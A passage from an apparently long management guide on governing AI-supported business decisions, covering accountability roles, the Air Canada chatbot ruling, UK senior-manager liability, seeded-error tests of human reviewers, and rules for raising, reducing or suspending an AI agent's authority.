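| Sources and a rejected option | Approve only tools that link claims to documents; log the options they generate | Send back papers that lack them |
| Opposite case | Give the opponent the same data and tools | Appoint the opponent and protect her from the deal's sponsor |
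| Disclosure | Log which files and prompts went into the draft | Require the statement in every paper |
| No AI vote | Keep AI accounts out of the voting system | Decide whether directors may ask AI how to vote |

The CIO can block public chatbots on company devices, but an outside director may read the papers on her own tablet. An approved tool that is easy to use will probably keep more confidential documents out of public chatbots than a ban would. The tool's logs also need protection, because prompts about an acquisition can reveal the target and the price.

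### What strict limits would cost

A board that keeps AI away from strategy to avoid bad advice may also lose good analysis. Heise online's *AI as boss* reports that GPT-4o did better than human decision-makers on many measures in a University of Cambridge simulation of the US car industry. The humans were 344 students and bank managers, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat a car company's board. The model also coped poorly with unexpected events, which strategic decisions often have to address. Still, this result and the finding that GPT-4's recommendations on their own improved screening make a complete ban hard to justify.

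Léonard Boussioux, who co-wrote the screening study, suggested in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that companies use AI for objective assessments to free people for more nuanced decisions. The five rules are compatible with this, because they let AI search, compare and calculate as much as the team wants. They mostly take up senior people's time. If they take 40 hours at €150 an hour, they add €6,000, which is trivial for a €70 million acquisition but excessive for a €20,000 budget line. The board should set a minimum size for decisions that need them.

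### One acquisition paper

Suppose a bank can buy a smaller competitor for €70 million. The competitor made a profit of €5 million last year, after three years of 12% annual growth, and an AI system drafts a board paper that assumes five more years of growth at that rate. The bank discounts future money at 10% a year and expects the competitor to be worth ten times its annual profit at the end of the fifth year. On those assumptions, the purchase is worth about €81 million today. At 4% growth, it is worth only €59 million. The bank breaks even if growth is just over 8%, so the decision depends largely on the growth rate, which the AI took from the recent trend.

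The CIO's staff keep the draft locked until three executives have entered their growth estimates, which are 3%, 5% and 6%. After reading the draft, they raise them to 8%, 9% and 10%, and the chair asks each of them what they learned. Two mention the chart of past profits, which they had already seen, and return to their first estimates. The third learned of a new agreement to lend through a chain of car dealers, which is a real reason to expect more growth.

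An analyst then checks the paper's figure for last year's profit against its source, the competitor's accounts, and finds that €500,000 came from the sale of a branch building. The ordinary profit was €4.5 million, hardly more than the year before. Profit would have to grow about 11% a year from there to justify the price. The logs also show that an early version of the paper considered buying only the competitor's car loans. A director who didn't work on the paper asks for a full page on that option.

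The head of risk argues against the purchase. She has AI search all 6,000 of the competitor's loan files, far more than her team could read before the deadline. It flags 140 loans that the competitor kept extending to borrowers who had fallen behind, and her staff check those files themselves. Under a complete ban on AI, the board would probably have missed this problem.

The final paper states that AI drafted the market analysis and searched the loan files, and that the finance director replaced the AI's 12% growth forecast with 5%. At 5% growth from €4.5 million, the competitor is worth about €55 million, before deducting any losses on the 140 loans. The directors vote without an AI recommendation and authorise an offer of up to €50 million. The seller may well refuse, and if the car-dealer agreement then succeeds, the bank will have missed a profitable purchase.

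## Assigning accountability for AI-supported decisions

If the bank overpays for its competitor or refuses a loan to a creditworthy bakery, somebody has to explain the mistake and correct it. Many companies name one person as "accountable for AI", but that phrase covers three different obligations.

*Answering for the outcome* means explaining why the bank refused the bakery a loan and whether its lending policy makes sense. *Answering for the system* means explaining whether the AI read the right accounts, ran the approved version and stayed within its permissions. *Legal liability* means paying the compensation or the fine, and it usually falls on the company, no matter which employee was at fault.

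A bank can wrongly refuse a loan even when its AI system works as intended. If the head of lending sets a cut-off that half the town's bakeries fail, the software is doing what she asked, so the CIO's staff have nothing to repair. If an update makes the AI treat a bakery's summer takings as its takings for the whole year, the system owner has to explain the fault, but the head of lending still has to find the customers the bank refused and reconsider their applications.

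### Why the two owners should be different people

The decision owner and the system owner should be different people, partly because the roles require different knowledge but mainly because each can check the other. A CIO who answers for both the AI system and the loans has a reason to blame a bad quarter for bakeries when a software fault caused the losses. A head of lending who also runs the system might loosen its settings in December, when her bonus depends on how much the bank lends. With two owners, either would have to persuade someone with different interests.

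The roles of decision owner and AI owner are easiest to merge by accident in the CIO's own department. If an AI agent resets passwords, that department both runs the agent and decides who gets a new password. To keep the roles separate, the head of IT support could own the decision while a manager in the security team owns the agent.

The main drawback of having two owners is that they can blame each other. The head of lending can say that the model was wrong, and the system owner can reply that she set the cut-off. The company can prevent much of this by writing down in advance who explains what. The system owner explains faults in data, permissions and software versions, and the decision owner explains the cut-off, the AI's authority level and the number of reviewers. Until someone finds the cause, the decision owner should answer for the result, because a refused customer shouldn't have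 to wait for an internal investigation.

A company with 12 employees may have only one person who can do both jobs. It could ask its outside accountant to check a sample of decisions each quarter.

### Who is accountable now

PwC's *Human oversight* (2026) cites research by CIO.com for PwC UK, which found that accountability for AI-supported decisions "sits with the technology function" in 63% of organisations. PwC considers this a poor check, because the person who oversees the technology often also has to ensure that its results are correct. In the worst cases, nobody is accountable for the consequences for the business.

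PwC advises companies on AI governance and does not give its survey's sample size or exact question. The respondents seem to have been mostly IT leaders, who may be inclined to name their own function. When Gartner (2025), a research firm, surveyed chief data and analytics officers, 70% said they were responsible for AI strategy and its operating model. The two questions differ, so both results could be right, but it makes sense to check who answered a survey before relying on it.

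Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that the CIO or head of IT decides on buying and adopting AI in 42% of organisations, the chief data or AI officer in 16%, and the chief executive in 10%. These figures don't directly show who answers for a bad AI-supported decision, but Schellman adds that organisations usually hold the buyer accountable when the tool causes harm. It calls this a "single point of failure", since an executive who chose a tool has a reason to rate its risks as low. Schellman sells AI assessments, and its summary doesn't state how many organisations took part.

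Schellman recommends keeping one executive ultimately accountable for AI governance, with the legal, security and business teams contributing their expertise. That could work for company-wide matters such as the inventory of AI tools, but not for individual loan decisions, because no single executive can judge whether a thousand refusals were right.

In June 2024, Gartner (2024) asked 1,808 people at one of its webinars who is accountable for AI initiatives, and warned that the results don't represent the market. Its press release states that "only a quarter of respondents aligned to a clear role." This most likely means that 25% named the CIO and the rest gave various other answers. ITPro's *Businesses still don’t know who’s accountable for AI at executive level* took it to mean that only 25% could identify the accountable person, and that all of them named the CIO. But ITPro also reports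 that 16% named an AI leader and 12% a business unit leader, so those respondents had identified someone too. Only 12% were unsure or thought the question didn't apply to them, so the poll doesn't show that three-quarters of executives had no idea who was accountable.

### Accountability without power

People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that naming someone responsible for "AI governance" was easy but achieves less than it appears to. IBM has found that two-thirds of CIOs and chief technology officers are accountable for AI they do not fully control. An executive in that position may be unable to prevent further bad decisions.

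The head of lending should be able to lower the AI's authority level the same day, without prior approval from the CIO or the vendor. She also needs a budget for reviewers. The system owner needs the power to refuse an update, return to the previous version and revoke the AI's credentials. Both need access to the logs.

Owners also need enough time to oversee their agents. A manager who owns 300 agents and does nothing else has about half an hour a month for each. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that organisations must establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. The number will depend on the work, but a company can at least count each owner's agents and ask when the owner last looked at them.

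If the people with power are out of sight, the blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". She compared a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, to a human operator who has little control over a system but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Much of the blame went to the operators, even though a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

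The clerks who approve conflicting invoices could easily end up in the same position. If they review all 2,000 a month and catch half of the 80 errors, 40 wrong payments still go out with a clerk's name on the approval. If the company disciplines whoever approved each wrong payment, it will eventually discipline the whole department, but the agent will still make the same mistakes and the clerks will have no more time to find them.

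But a clerk can also use the crumple zone as an excuse. If she approved 200 invoices in ten minutes without opening one, she didn't do a job she could have done. The company can ask whether a competent colleague with the same screen and workload would probably have caught the error. If it shows the case to ten colleagues and only three notice the problem, it should change the screen or the workload before it blames her.

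### What happens when AI gets a job title

Some companies blur accountability further by describing AI agents as employees. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and personnel, 23% of whom said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers, from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group, then tested whether describing AI as an employee affects how carefully managers check its work.

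About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment, and the researchers analysed results from the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Finance managers checked budgets, and personnel managers checked job descriptions. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The rest read that the author was Alex, a recently hired human. Within each field, all three groups got the same documents.

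Across all 813 managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It made a difference only among managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts.

| Managers in organisations with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors they caught | 37% | About 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when asking could cost them | 50% | About 72% |
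| Share of accountability they took themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Share of accountability they gave the AI | 19% | About 27% |

Wiles and colleagues found no comparable drop in performance among managers who thought a human had written the documents, so calling the author an employee was not enough to make managers careless. Perhaps a manager feels she is checking her own work when she uses a tool, but supervising someone else's when the author is an AI employee. Unlike a human subordinate, however, the AI can't lose a bonus or a job. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

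The requests for another reviewer are harder to interpret. Nearly every manager asked for one when it was free. In the version with stakes, managers gained three tickets if they asked after catching fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they asked after catching more. These managers had missed well over half the errors on average, so asking for help was often the right choice, and the "AI employee" label made their requests match their performance better. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles said managers were "kicking it down the road". A company would still have to pay for two reviews, the first of which had become less careful.

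The paper reports a 16% decline, while Kropp, Bedard and colleagues report in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* that managers found 18% fewer errors. Both figures compare the AI employee with the AI tool. The 16% is the fall in a combined accuracy score that also penalises false alarms. The share of errors caught fell by about 19%, from 37% to 30%, so the 18% probably describes this measure in a slightly different version of the analysis.

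More seriously, some accounts apply the 18% to managers in general. Kropp and colleagues' summary cites "more than 1,200 managers", and O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, writes simply that people caught 18% fewer errors. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations with AI on the chart, the result is based on roughly 190 people, or about 60 for each label.

The findings also call for caution because companies chose for themselves whether to put AI on their charts, so their managers may differ in ways that nobody measured. The researchers checked company size, daily AI use and employment in the technology industry, and none of these produced the same pattern. The shifts in accountability are statistically weaker than the drop in errors caught, and the paper is a preliminary draft. However, Bedard (2026) publicly registered the planned outcomes for *AI Framing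 and Review Behavior* in January 2026, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

A company would lose little by acting on the finding anyway, because Kropp and colleagues report that treating AI as an employee didn't meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it. The CIO can give agents plain names such as "invoice matching" and list each one under its human owner. Wiles recommends holding that owner responsible when the agent does something wrong, which is fair only if the owner has the powers described above.

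### The company answers for its chatbot

Customers can hold a company responsible for its AI, whatever the company calls it. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total, and Air Canada refused to refund part of the fare.

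In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

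Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada chatbot ruling came from a tribunal, not a court. Barry Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental development of existing law, which had already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. The case may not have involved generative AI, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Still, the chatbot only gave information, and its mistake cost the airline money.

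The ruling required Air Canada to pay Moffatt, but it didn't establish who at the airline should have noticed that the chatbot and the web page gave different information. If one person had been responsible for the bereavement policy everywhere customers could read it, that person would have had a reason to compare the two. The system owner couldn't have known which version was correct without asking.

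### Personal responsibility in UK banks

A company can pay damages without any manager changing what they do. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime addresses this in financial services. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms. It followed the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to establish which executive was responsible for which failure.

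Under the regime, regulators approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager. But they must prove that the manager didn't take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

In the UK, a bank's CIO can be fined personally for failing to oversee a supplier. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them had trouble reaching their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, also fined TSB's former CIO, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed and supervised its IT supplier properly. A CIO who accepts a vendor's assurance that a new AI model is ready takes a similar risk,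 although the TSB case didn't involve AI.

The regime suits AI in two ways. It places responsibility on people senior enough to change a system, so a clerk is less likely to be blamed in their place. It also judges managers by what they did beforehand, not only by the result. A system owner who tested an update on old loan files and kept the previous version ready has a good defence, even if the tests missed a rare fault.

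Copying the regime carries several risks. A manager who fears a personal penalty may reject useful AI, or insist that a junior employee approve every output so that someone else's name is on the decision. That would create the crumple zone the regime should prevent. Fear of punishment can discourage people from reporting faults early, when they are easiest to fix. And because the test is whether a manager took reasonable steps, she may spend her time collecting signed risk assessments instead of checking the system.

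A senior person can become a scapegoat too. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the TSB failure, also criticised the board for not asking enough questions before the move. When the AI comes from a vendor, it is even harder to say what one executive should reasonably have known, because the company may be unable to inspect the model.

An ordinary company can borrow the written statement, though it can't ban anyone from an industry and probably shouldn't imitate the fines. One page for each owner is enough if it lists the owner's decisions or systems, powers and deputy, and the owner updates it before leaving the job. The company can also apply the reasonable-steps test when it investigates a failure, and promise not to penalise people for honest mistakes they report promptly.

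### One refused loan

The bakery's application for €40,000 is a good test of whether these roles are clear. The AI system recommends refusal, and the loan officer agrees.

| Question | Person | Power the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides this case? | The loan officer | To approve the loan against the AI's advice, with enough time to read the file |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The head of small-business lending, as decision owner | To change the cut-off and the AI's authority level, and to hire reviewers |
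| Who operates the system? | A manager on the CIO's staff, as system owner | To refuse or reverse updates and correct the data |
| Who reviews the refusal? | A second loan officer who didn't handle the application | To overturn it |
| Who can stop the system? | Either owner alone, or a duty engineer at night | To revoke the AI's credentials without further approval |
| Who answers to the baker? | The bank, through a named person in the lending department | To explain the reasons and reopen the case |

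The baker calls the person named in the refusal letter and says her sales have been growing. The second loan officer opens the original accounts and sees that the AI treated six months of takings as a full year's. He overturns the refusal and reports the fault. The system owner discovers that an update three weeks earlier had made the AI skip pages in accounts from one bookkeeping program.

The head of lending immediately stops officers from using AI recommendations for customers who use that program. The system owner restores the previous version and searches the logs. The bank has refused 90 applications since the update, and 24 of them, including the baker's, came with accounts from that program. The second loan officer and a colleague review the other 23 by hand and reverse eight more refusals.

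The system owner has to explain why the update went live without a test on old loan files, and the head of lending has to explain why nobody noticed the missing months. All seven officers who handled the 24 applications missed the problem, so it would be unfair to single out the one who refused the baker. The head of lending finds that the screen shows total takings but not the period they cover, and that officers have eight minutes for each file. She asks the system owner to add the dates and gives officers fewer files a day.

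The named person in the lending department then writes to the nine customers to explain and to offer to proceed with their loans. One has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, so the legal department works out whether the bank owes her compensation. If the vendor's contract required notice of updates and the vendor gave none, the bank may be able to recover some of the cost.

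## Checking whether the policy works and revising it

A baker's complaint was the only reason the bank learned that its AI was skipping pages. Officers had reviewed every recommendation for three weeks without noticing, so an ordinary monthly report would have shown no problem. To find such faults sooner, a company has to measure whether its limits and reviews catch errors, which is harder than measuring whether people use them.

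### What the usual numbers can show

Approval rates are easy to misread. Suppose the clerks at the invoice gate receive the 800 conflicting invoices a month that ordinary code can't settle, and approve 784 of them, or 98%. Three different situations would produce that same rate.

| Situation | Errors in the queue | Errors caught | Correct invoices refused | Errors paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has improved and the clerks are careful | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
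| The agent is as before and the clerks skim | 68 | 16 | 0 | 52 |
| The agent is as before and the clerks refuse at random | 68 | 1 | 15 | 67 |

If *e* is the error rate in the queue, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct invoices that clerks refuse, then

share refused = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The company gets only the left side from the approval log, so it has to measure at least two of the other three numbers separately. Setting a target for the approval rate would make matters worse, because a clerk can meet it without opening any invoices.

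Override rates have the same weakness. A low rate may mean that the AI is good, or that employees expect a smaller bonus if they disagree with it. A sudden change in the rate is more useful. If overrides for one supplier triple in the week after a software update, the system owner should investigate without waiting to learn whether the AI or the employees are right.

A very short review time can reveal a careless review, since nobody can compare an invoice with a contract in two seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because a clerk may leave an invoice open for six minutes while away from the desk. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. If a team of clerks spends one minute on each of 400 invoices and 11 minutes on each of another 400, its average is six minutes, as planned, even though it barely checked the first 400. The share of reviews below a minimum time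 is therefore a better figure to report than the average.

Counting exceptions to the policy shows how often it doesn't fit the work. US federal agencies can waive some safeguards for high-impact AI. In FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested watching these waivers for signs of how risk management is going. But if a company has no exceptions, its rules may be good, or its employees may have stopped asking for exceptions.

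Incident counts depend on how thoroughly a company checks for incidents. If it starts checking for duplicate payments and its recorded incidents rise from three a quarter to nine, the agent may be no worse than before. A clean record also doesn't rule out rare disasters such as the $2 million fraud described earlier, which has a 30% chance of not happening in the first six months.

Two direct measurements fill most of these gaps. Auditors can check a random sample of the agent's payments to estimate its error rate, and the company can plant errors to see whether the clerks catch them.

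### Planting errors in the queue

A *seeded error* is a known error that the company places in a review queue to measure the detection rate. For the invoice gate, an auditor copies old invoices known to be correct and changes one detail in each, such as the price, the quantity or the bank account. In the queue, the copies look like any other request from the agent. The payments system tags them so that it never pays one, and the clerks can't see the tags. Anthropic's test of permission prompts worked in a similar way.

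If the clerks catch 50 of 100 seeded errors, the estimated detection rate is 50%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*d* × (1 − *d*) ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of seeded errors. For 100 errors, that is about 10 percentage points either way. If the clerks catch 10 of 20, the estimate is still 50%, but the margin is about 22 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors.

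The larger test costs $500 in review time, and the company may not need it. At the queue's error rate of 8.5% and a detection rate of 28%, a review pays for itself if an uncaught error would cost the company more than $210. If errors usually cost $300, reviews are worthwhile at every detection rate in the range, and the test with 20 seeded errors was enough to show this. If errors usually cost $150, reviews are worthwhile only when clerks catch more than 39% of errors, and the company needs the larger test to find out whether they do.

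Planting errors also makes them more common, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so the test may overstate the clerks' detection rate. Planting 100 errors in one month would raise the share of invoices with an error from 8.5% to about 19%. Planting 20 a month would raise it only to about 11%, but the full result would take five months, and the agent or the staff might change in that time. With either schedule, it is safer to assume that the true detection rate is somewhat lower than the measured rate.

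The kind of error matters too, because a misspelled supplier name is easier to spot than a delivery that never arrived. Auditors should therefore copy the errors they have found in real payments, in roughly the same proportions, although this leaves out kinds of error that nobody has found yet.

Rechecking invoices that the clerks have approved avoids both problems, because it doesn't change the queue. If the clerks catch half of the 68 errors, the other 34 will be among about 766 approved invoices, and a random sample of 200 would include about nine of them. Checking that sample would take the auditors 20 hours and show only that the detection rate is probably between 35% and 68%. Rechecking a sample once or twice a year would still show whether the seeded tests are badly misleading.

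The company should tell clerks that it plants errors, but not when, and should avoid ranking clerks by how many they catch. If three clerks share 100 planted errors, each sees about 33, so each clerk's catch rate has a margin of error of about 17 points. A clerk who catches 45% may be as good as one who catches 60%.

### When to change the AI's authority

A CIO should write the rules for changing an authority level before the results arrive, because a manager who has promised savings will tend to read a borderline result generously. For the agent that pays matching invoices, the rules might look like this.

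| Change | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap from $4,000 to $6,000 | No errors in 1,800 audited invoices between those amounts | The head of accounts, in writing |
| Reduce authority | Three or more errors in a monthly random sample of 200 payments | The rule applies at once, and the head of accounts can reverse it |
| Suspend the agent | One payment to an account not on file, one action outside its permissions, or a gap in the logs | Either owner alone |
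| Retest | A new model, prompt, data source or permission | The system owner runs the test, and the head of accounts accepts the result |

Raising the AI's authority requires the strongest evidence. The $4,000 cap was calculated from an error rate of 0.25% and a detection rate of 50%. The same calculation supports a $6,000 cap only if the error rate is below about 0.17%, or one in 600. If auditors find no errors in *n* invoices, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so they would need to check 1,800 invoices without finding an error. At 150 invoices a month in that range, the audit would take a year.

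This test is hard to pass, even for an agent that is accurate enough for the higher cap. An agent with a true error rate of one in 1,000, for example, has only about a 17% chance of getting through 1,800 invoices without an error. The company could accept weaker evidence and raise the cap in smaller steps, as long as it decides this beforehand.

Reducing the AI's authority should be quicker than expanding it, because waiting for proof costs money. At an error rate of 0.25%, a monthly sample of 200 payments will contain three or more errors only about once in six years, so a rule that reduces authority at three errors will rarely cause a false alarm. If the rate jumps to 2%, the sample has a 76% chance of triggering the rule in the first month.

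The company then needs a fallback it can staff. At an error rate of 2%, the calculation that produced the $4,000 cap gives $500, and the clerks couldn't review every invoice above that. If the errors come mainly from one group of suppliers, the company can send only that group's invoices to the clerks. Otherwise, it may have to restore the previous version of the agent and hold any invoices that aren't yet due.

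Suspending an agent shouldn't depend on a calculation, since one payment to an unknown account may be the first of many. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026) recommends deploying an agent only if it has an owner and is registered, observable and stoppable. These are also good conditions for letting it keep running. If an agent's owner leaves and nobody takes over, the agent should stop until somebody does.

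### Retesting after a model change

An error rate applies only to the version of the AI system that was tested. The technology executives in IBM's study put the average useful life of an AI model at roughly 14 months, and 71% named the availability of better models as the main reason for replacing one. An authority level renewed once a year may therefore rest on tests of a model the company no longer uses. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reports similar concerns from technology leaders.

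The company can keep 500 old invoices with known correct answers and run both versions on them. Even if the old version gets 20 wrong and the new one only 10, the company should read the new version's errors. Six of the ten might be invoices that the old version handled correctly, all in a foreign currency. The company could then adopt the new version and send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk. The vendor shouldn't see the test invoices, because it might use them for training, and a later version would then score well without being better at the job.

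Next, the new version can run alongside the old one for a few weeks, proposing payments but making none. This catches problems that old invoices can't reveal, such as a supplier's new format.

The company may also need to retest the clerks when it adopts a better model. If the model reduces the errors in their queue from 68 to 17 a month, they may become less alert. Even if they caught only 25% of errors instead of 50%, missed errors would fall from 34 to about 13 a month. But the company would be paying for 800 reviews to catch about four errors, and it might prefer to use the clerks' time elsewhere.

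### A simulation of adjustable authority

Companies could also adjust AI's authority continuously as evidence comes in. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* tested this in a computer simulation of investment decisions, with no real company or staff. Each decision was a weighted mix of the AI's recommendation and one from an established method. The weight on the AI could range from zero to one, and the policy reduced it when the evidence became uncertain, unstable or unfavourable.

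The table gives average annual growth over 500 simulated runs for each kind of AI.

| Simulated AI | Established method alone | AI alone | Adjustable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Works at first, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improves over time | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Reliable | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With adjustable authority, the largest fall in the portfolio's value averaged 12.5% when the AI failed, compared with 34.8% for the AI alone. When the AI improved, the same caution reduced annual growth by 2.5 percentage points. If the AI was bad throughout, the company would have done slightly better without it.

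The simulation also compared the adjustable policy with five simpler ones. One that favoured the established method scored best when the AI's performance stayed poor, while the adjustable policy scored best in the other three cases. However, the adjustable policy had an advantage because it was designed to maximise that score. On investment return relative to risk, it only tied with a rule that relied on the AI whenever its reported confidence was high enough.

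These percentages don't apply to invoices or loans. An investment also shows a gain or loss quickly, unlike a decision to reject a job applicant. But the trade-off probably still applies. A company with strict rules for giving an AI more authority will lose some of the benefit of a good AI, and it can reduce that loss by gathering evidence faster.

### IBM's survey of 2,000 executives

A company's own tests can't show whether a different policy would have served it better, so it helps to look at other companies. The largest recent comparison is the IBM study already mentioned. Between January and April 2026, IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories and 19 industries. Their organisations averaged $14.4 billion in revenue and about 33,500 employees.

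IBM scored each organisation's control over its AI agents on seven features: ownership, access controls, monitoring, override mechanisms, risk assessment before launch, rollback and a formal governance framework. It combined them using structural equation modelling, a statistical method that uses several related answers to infer a quality that can't be observed directly.

Organisations had an average of 54 AI agent incidents in the past year. IBM (2026) defines an incident as an unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. About 17% of incidents, or nine a year, took more than four hours to contain. Compared with organisations that rely on manual governance, those that build controls into their systems had 25% fewer incidents, deployed 16 times as many agents and had operating margins 18% higher.

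The figure of 54 almost certainly undercounts errors. IBM's respondents expect an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, 38% more than today, which implies about 1,200 now. The study describes each agent as making hundreds or even thousands of decisions a day. Even at 100 decisions a day for 250 days, 1,200 agents would make 30 million decisions a year, so 54 incidents would be fewer than one in 500,000, whereas the invoice agent gets one in 100 wrong. Executives presumably counted only the failures that somebody noticed and reported to them, and 70% of them said teams deploy technology faster than IT can track.

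This also weakens the comparison between the two groups. If organisations with built-in controls have 16 times as many agents and 25% fewer incidents in total, their incidents per agent are about 95% lower. Better controls might explain part of that gap, but the two groups may also differ in what they call an agent or an incident.

Causation could also run the other way. A company with high margins can afford engineers to build controls, and a company that already has good software can launch agents more easily. IBM warns that these associations do not prove causality. It also sells AI and consulting services, so it benefits if executives conclude they need to redesign their systems.

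In IBM's study, manual governance refers to human oversight of every *deployment* decision, meaning whether to launch an agent, and the study counts override mechanisms as a sign of good control. It does not settle whether a clerk should approve a conflicting invoice. CIO Dive reported the results without IBM's warning and described manual governance as human approval of every AI output, which would make the study look like evidence against approval gates. Another reason for caution is that companies with mature controls may be unusual in many ways, since PwC found that only 7% of organisations have consistently embedded oversight.

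### What independent auditors found

Auditors can check claims that survey researchers have to take on trust. New York City's hiring-algorithm law, Local Law 144, requires employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The New York State Comptroller examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the results.

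The auditors used methods close to a seeded test. They called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible for the law. They also reviewed the 32 published bias audits that the department had checked. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones.

The department's own figures showed few complaints and one violation in 32 reviews, so a manager who saw only those figures could have concluded that employers were obeying the law. The department's staff hadn't used its formal workbook for such reviews. A company can cheaply copy both methods by having someone submit a test complaint about an AI decision and having an outsider repeat 30 completed reviews.

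Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from operation. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although its own inventory showed that an independent review was incomplete. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system.

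Moving an AI use to a lower risk category may be correct, but it can also raise the compliance rate without improving anything else. If six of a company's ten high-risk uses comply with its policy, the rate is 60%. If the company moves three of the other four to a lower category, the rate rises to 86%. The register should therefore record every downgrade, and someone who doesn't own the system should review the reason.

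Inventories are another weak point. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found that 73 of the 82 AI uses on the department's list lacked the required security authorisation, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. The department had compiled the list from annual self-reports, so nobody could verify that it was complete. The inspector general warned that relying on self-reports can create a false sense of security and contribute to shadow AI.

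New York City has a similar problem with its own AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Comptroller's August 2026 follow-up found that the city had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools, according to City & State (2026). The record number may mean that agencies are using more tools or reporting them better, but neither would show that the tools work well.

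When records are missing, staff may still have done the work. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that the Treasury's tax inspector general examined five high-impact AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service and found no records of data-quality tests for four of them. Staff said they had checked the data, which may well be true, but without records their successors can't repeat the tests.

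Unclear responsibilities can delay a policy too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommended that the Defense Department's chief AI office define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum meant to resolve problems with responsible AI.

All these audits covered public bodies, and they mostly examined whether staff followed procedures, so an agency could pass every check and still make poor decisions with AI. But an agency that can't list its AI systems is unlikely to find out whether they lead to good decisions.

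### Workarounds and shadow AI

Policies can also fail because people avoid them. More than two-thirds of the technology leaders in IBM's study said that business units bypass IT to adopt AI. Akira Bell, CIO and security chief at the research company Mathematica, told a panel that her company had stopped calling its process governance because staff saw governance as the obstacle. Mathematica now presents its framework as "enablement". In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, Bell said that the ways people got around governance worried her.

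Bell said the new name helped her team avoid the negative associations of the old one, but she gave no figures. A new name is unlikely to help much if approval for a tool still takes two months. A company that tries this should measure, before and after the change, how long employees wait for an answer and how many unapproved tools it finds.

Asking managers is not enough to find those tools. Suppose the CIO's staff find 40 unapproved AI tools in network logs and 30 in expense claims, with 20 on both lists. The logs include two-thirds of the tools in the expense claims. If they include two-thirds of all the tools, the total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten remain undiscovered. This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two lists are independent. A free chatbot on an employee's own phone would appear on neither, so the true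 number is probably higher.

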